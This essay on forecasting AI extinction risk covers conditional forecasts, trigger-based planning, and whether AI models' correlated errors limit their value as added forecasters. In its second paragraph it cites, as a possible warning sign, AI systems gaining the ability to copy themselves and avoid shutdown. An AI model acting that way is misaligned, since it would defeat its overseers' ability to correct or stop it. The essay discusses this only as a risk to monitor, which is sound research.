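Conditional questions ask how an estimate would change if something else happened. In a survey after the XPT, the superforecasters who replied gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. They gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance. A reader who now gives it a 60% chance can update the extinction estimate to about 0.6% without surveying them again. This works only if their 1% was sound, which is harder to judge. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because officials who know that an event has a 20% chance still don't know whether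 a particular policy would change it. They want forecasts of how AI would develop under different policies.

The adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the camps closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's illustration of a question this good, a sceptic who starts at 1% and gives the warning sign a 20% chance of appearing might move to 3.4% if it appears and 0.4% if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two new forecasts must average to the original 1% (0.2 × 3.4% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 1%).

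The Institute calculated that the METR question would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. So the two camps will probably disagree almost as much in 2030 as they do now. They could agree in advance on what to do if the sign appears, even though their probabilities would still differ.

Besides the automation of AI research, Sarma and colleagues propose another trigger. If an AI system completes a software project lasting several weeks without help, planners should revisit any assumption that AGI is far off. However, a disaster could happen before a trigger does. Sarma and colleagues also want planners to prepare for plausible, serious scenarios without first agreeing how likely they are, as in military planning and bank stress tests.

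None of these responses lets a decision-maker avoid probabilities altogether. Carlsmith writes that our actions often express bets about the future even when nobody has made a forecast. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large trials to rely on when they warned against launching. It argues that rough, contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Institute's research director, says that people debating policy already assume these risks are big enough to matter, and that it is better to state the assumption openly.

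*Big Bang, Low Bar* also considers the worry that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This is true even of the sceptics' figure of 0.12%. Governments spend large sums studying large asteroid impacts, though Ord and colleagues put the yearly chance of one at about one in a billion. That comes to less than one in ten million over the rest of the century, and the sceptics' figure is more than 15,000 times higher.

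According to the table of safeguards, a government that declines the $10 billion safeguard is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 0.2%, which is close to the sceptics' view and far from either pooled figure. It may have other reasons, such as doubting that the safeguard would halve the risk. In that case, its decision implies only that the probability of disaster, multiplied by the share of the risk that the safeguard would remove, is less than 0.1%.

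## Using AI models as additional forecasters

A panel to forecast AI disasters takes months to recruit and may end up with about twenty members. AI models can answer the same questions within minutes, so an organiser could add hundreds of their forecasts to the twenty human ones. The added forecasts would improve the pooled forecast only if they reflect relevant knowledge and their errors differ from one another's and from those of the human forecasts.

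### How accurate AI forecasters were in 2026

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions on world events. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), people took the first two places in the spring contest and an AI system came third. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the next contest. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

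Luck matters a lot over fifty questions. Metaculus also runs a separate comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that use AI models to research and answer questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led that round by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

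The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The last column of the table shows what each score means if the professionals gave that outcome 60%.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | Bots' probability when the professionals say 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
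| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than a team of the ten best. If the bots' errors had been unbiased and unrelated, the larger team would have scored worse only if its bots' average squared distance from the best possible forecast had been more than 27 times the top ten's average. More likely, the weaker bots tended to make the same mistakes.

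These tournaments mostly ask about events a few weeks or months away. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, comes closer to testing forecasts of unprecedented events because it includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) lists several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The Institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about "novel, one-off events".

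But Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, none clearly beat that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their scores therefore don't show that either knew anything about novel events beyond what the price already reflected. The superforecasters' answers also date from 2024, so the Institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast* (2026) and adds that an AI anchored to market data "will move when the market moves".

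There is better evidence that an AI system can improve a market's forecasts. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) used 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets to test a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone.

For unbiased forecasts, giving a less accurate one a small weight alongside a better one reduces the expected squared error whenever

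ρ × σ₂ < σ₁

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors of the better and the worse forecast, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the AI's typical error is 25% larger than the market's, it still helps as long as ρ is below 0.8.

### Three companies' models on the same questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how strongly the errors of different companies' models are correlated. Spiro gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the titles and backgrounds of 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones.

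All three models belong to an older generation than the bots that matched the professionals. They may also have learned some of the answers during training, since many of the questions had resolved before the models were built. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models answered it confidently and correctly, which happened for 27% of the questions. Without those questions the correlation was 0.78, so leaks don't explain the correlation.

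Part of the correlation arises because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters pick numbers at random between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen. Their picks have a variance of 1/12 and the outcomes have a variance of 1/4, so their errors have a correlation of (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75. This is almost as high as the correlation between the models' errors, even though these forecasters share no information or beliefs.

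The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors is still the right figure for working out how much averaging would help. Averaging the three models would remove about 15% of the variance of a typical model's errors. But we can't tell from this correlation how much of the shared error came from shared misconceptions and how much from events nobody could have predicted. That makes it hard to interpret Spiro's comparison with human crowds, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 according to an earlier study.

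The same data contain clearer signs of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores were between 0.16 and 0.18, while the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084, so forecasters with the crowd's information could have avoided about half of the models' squared error. The crowd had an advantage because it could follow the news while a question was open.

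Spiro also checked whether Metaculus users had begun to copy the models, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but their movement towards the truth explained this shift. After adjusting for that movement, a model forecast 10 points above the crowd's was associated with an additional rise of only 0.2 points in the crowd's forecast, which was not statistically significant. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, and the data are compatible with a rise of up to 0.7 points. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and people with less experience may rely more on an AI's answer.

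Measurements on newer models are scarce. In Beaumaster and Schrater's test, three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 judged teammates and were wrong together almost as often as one copy was wrong. This result does not show how often models from different companies would be wrong together when forecasting events.

### Thirty answers from one model

In a larger recent experiment, models estimated quantities, whose true values can lie between two estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small models that anyone can download. The 529 main questions were Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. The models answered without searching for information.

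Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1 and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2. They split each error into three parts:

error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all the questions, and c is the difference between its average error on this question and μ. The last part, u, varies from one answer to the next. Each model answered each question about 350 times, which was enough to estimate c and u separately.

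Differences between questions, c, accounted for a median of 91% of the variance, so thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Teams of thirty reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer, and by 5.4% at most.

Fortuna and Bertalanič simulated an ideal case in which teams' errors were as large as the real ones but equally likely to be too high or too low. In that case, teams of thirty had 74% to 79% less error than a single answer. The real teams achieved a median of 2.2% of that improvement.

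Copies of a model erred independently around the model's usual estimate for a question: if one copy answered above it, the next was no more likely to do so. But because the answers scattered around that estimate instead of the truth, averaging thirty of them gave a precise value for the estimate and kept its error.

No ordinary averaging rule can remove an error shared by every copy of a model. Suppose the true value is one million, which is 6 on a scale of powers of ten, and a model's estimates for that question are on average 0.8 too high on that scale. Three copies answer 6.6, 6.8 and 7.3, which differ from the model's average answer of 6.8 by −0.2, 0 and +0.5. The mean of the answers is 6.9, which is the truth plus the shared error of 0.8 plus the mean deviation of 0.1. The median is 6.8, which is the truth plus the same 0.8 plus the median deviation of 0.

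The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all share the property that adding a number a to every answer adds a to the result:

g(x₁ + a, …, xₙ + a) = g(x₁, …, xₙ) + a

Every answer contains the common error μ + c, so the pooled estimate does too. Even if the individual deviations cancelled completely, the estimate would still be about six times too high (10^0.8). The geometric mean of odds likewise preserves any common error in the log odds, and extremizing enlarges it by multiplying the log odds.

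Removing the common error requires information beyond the models' answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried a correction based on questions with known answers. It removed the overall bias μ but not the errors on particular questions. For an unprecedented event, there may be no similar questions with known answers.

They also let teams of models debate for three rounds. Debate reduced the disagreement within teams by 93%, leaving the models nearly unanimous by the last round, but it changed the variance of the common error by a median of only 0.9%. Models that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's gained at least as much accuracy as those that debated. The students in Zurich also came to agree without becoming much more accurate as a group, but the effect was more extreme in the models.

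| What Fortuna and Bertalanič tried | Effect on error |
|---|---|
| Averaging thirty answers from one model | 1.7% lower than one answer (median) |
| Three rounds of debate | about 2% lower than one answer |
| Making the models' answers more random | changed a team's error by about 1% at most |
| Mixing five models of similar accuracy | 6.6% lower than those models' own teams |

Mixing different models helped most, but none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. The errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so even a huge mixed crowd is equivalent to only about 1.7 independent forecasters. All 15 models also overestimated on average, so averaging more models did not reduce that bias.

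The models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated those above it. A typical model would underestimate a quantity of one billion by a factor of about six. Sunstein's colleagues likewise underestimated the weight of a space shuttle's fuel. This pattern explained only about 17% of the error the models had in common, so most of that error was specific to each question.

These models were weak forecasters by 2026 standards. Their answers were within a factor of about three of the truth on only 12% to 34% of the questions, and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%. The best models would presumably make much smaller errors, but how much averaging helps depends on what fraction of the error the forecasts have in common, and we can't infer that fraction for larger models from this experiment.

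### Where the common errors come from

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, since all the major ones train on large parts of the public internet. If most articles on a subject repeat a wrong figure, every model may learn it. Spiro also suggests that the later stage of training, in which companies adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, may push models towards similar habits. Alur and colleagues suspect that this stage makes models too cautious, so that they forecast, for example, 60% for an event with an 85% chance.

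No decisive test supports either explanation. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that errors in the answer key or features of the questions could also make models appear to share errors. They flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' common error by only about 5%.

Models may have inherited some errors from people. Spiro compared forecasts in five subject areas and found that the Metaculus crowd's forecasts from before ChatGPT's release tended to be too high or too low in the same areas as the models' forecasts (correlation 0.87). Five areas are too few to be sure, and the resemblance disappeared in the 60 questions that resolved later. If the pattern is real, adding models to a human crowd would reinforce mistakes that people already make.

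Forecasting bots also search the news, which gives them information that was not in their training data but can lead them all to the same wrong article. Searching can also add variety. In the system built by Alur and colleagues, each run chose its own searches, so different runs could find different evidence, unlike the small models that answered Fermi questions from memory. They found that single runs were unstable, partly because a run might miss a key fact, and that averaging many runs was essential for good results.

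### Giving each model different documents to read

If forecasters' errors overlap because they read the same things, an organiser could give them different things to read. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, built a system that does this. It collects documents about a question, gives the most relevant half to every copy of a model, and divides the rest among them. The copies then exchange arguments and the documents they cite, but not their probabilities, so that none can copy another's number.

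Li and colleagues first worked out how much this should help. Suppose a copy's error is a weighted average of an error from the common documents, with weight s, and an error from its private documents, with weight 1 − s. If private errors are unrelated to one another and to the common error, and all the errors have the same variance, the correlation between two copies is

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

This is 1 if the copies read all the same documents, 0.5 if half of the weight is on documents they share, and about 0.16 if 30% is.

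On 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 231 from another collection, the system's Brier scores were 13% and 18% better than those of the strongest alternative method. When every copy read the same documents, most of the gain from discussion disappeared. On one Polymarket question, copies with identical documents all relied on the same misleading document and got a Brier score of 0.46. When the documents were divided among the copies, one copy reached a different view and corrected the others with its argument, which improved the score to 0.07.

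The share of documents that were private mattered less than the formula implies. Accuracy was about the same whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the documents were common to all copies, and fell sharply only when every document was. Copies pass on the documents they cite, so they can all end up with similar information. The gain seems to depend on at least one copy reading each document before seeing the others' responses.

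Part of the gain on the Polymarket questions may come from a final adjustment, which Li and colleagues tuned on those same questions. It pulls forecasts towards 30% because their models were overconfident in "yes". They used the same settings on the second collection, where the gain was larger, so the tuning can't explain the whole gain. The adjustment lowers a 60% forecast to 45%, whereas Alur and colleagues would raise it because they found their models too cautious. Each correction suited the models and questions it was made for, so nobody could tell which one to use for a new kind of event.

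Dividing documents among the models also works only if the documents contain separate evidence. If ten articles all repeat the same company's announcement, models given different articles still get the same evidence. The private errors in the formula would then be correlated, and the models' agreement would be only weak evidence that they were right. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026), the winning bots in its tournaments used about 1.7 distinct research sources, compared with about 1.0 for the others, although the winners' makers may also have been more careful in other ways.

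### Mixing people and models on a question without precedent

People and AI models made the same mistake on at least one important question of this kind. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI published a solution in September. Any weighted average of the human and AI forecasts would also have been 5%.

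Models are more likely to help by finding public information that people overlook. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament appear to have missed Minerva's published record on the MATH benchmark, and most of the panel forecasting the Millennium Prize Problems seem to have overlooked the two-year wait in the question's rules. A model could find either fact in minutes and share it with all the forecasters. It could also propose reference classes that the panel hadn't considered, though people would still have to decide which ones fit.

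AI models are less useful for the conditional questions that help with decisions, such as how a safeguard would change the chance of a disaster. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander that they still considered the systems worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The Institute is now testing the systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the results differ. Researchers can't replay a real disaster, so good results in the game would again have to carry over to a different kind of question.

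An organiser who adds models must also decide how much weight to give them. Suppose 40 people put the chance of an event at 10%, and 60 runs of one model put it at 2%. The average of all 100 forecasts is 5.2%. Adding another 300 runs at 2% lowers it to 2.8%, although nobody has learned anything new. Counting all the runs as a single forecaster would avoid this, but the model would get a weight of 1 in 41 and the average would be 9.8%. Weighting the people and the model equally would give 6%. Organisers can use past questions to find the best weighting for elections or interest rates, but the best weighting for an unprecedented event could be quite different.

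If panel members read the model's forecast first, they may move towards it, and any agreement would then partly reflect its influence. It is safer to record people's forecasts and reasons before showing them the model's. The organiser can then compare the evidence behind the two. If the model gives 2% because of a document that no panel member has read, the panel should read it. If the model's forecast is based on the same three articles as everyone else's, it is just another interpretation of those articles, and running the model a thousand times would only give a more precise estimate of the forecast it tends to produce from them.
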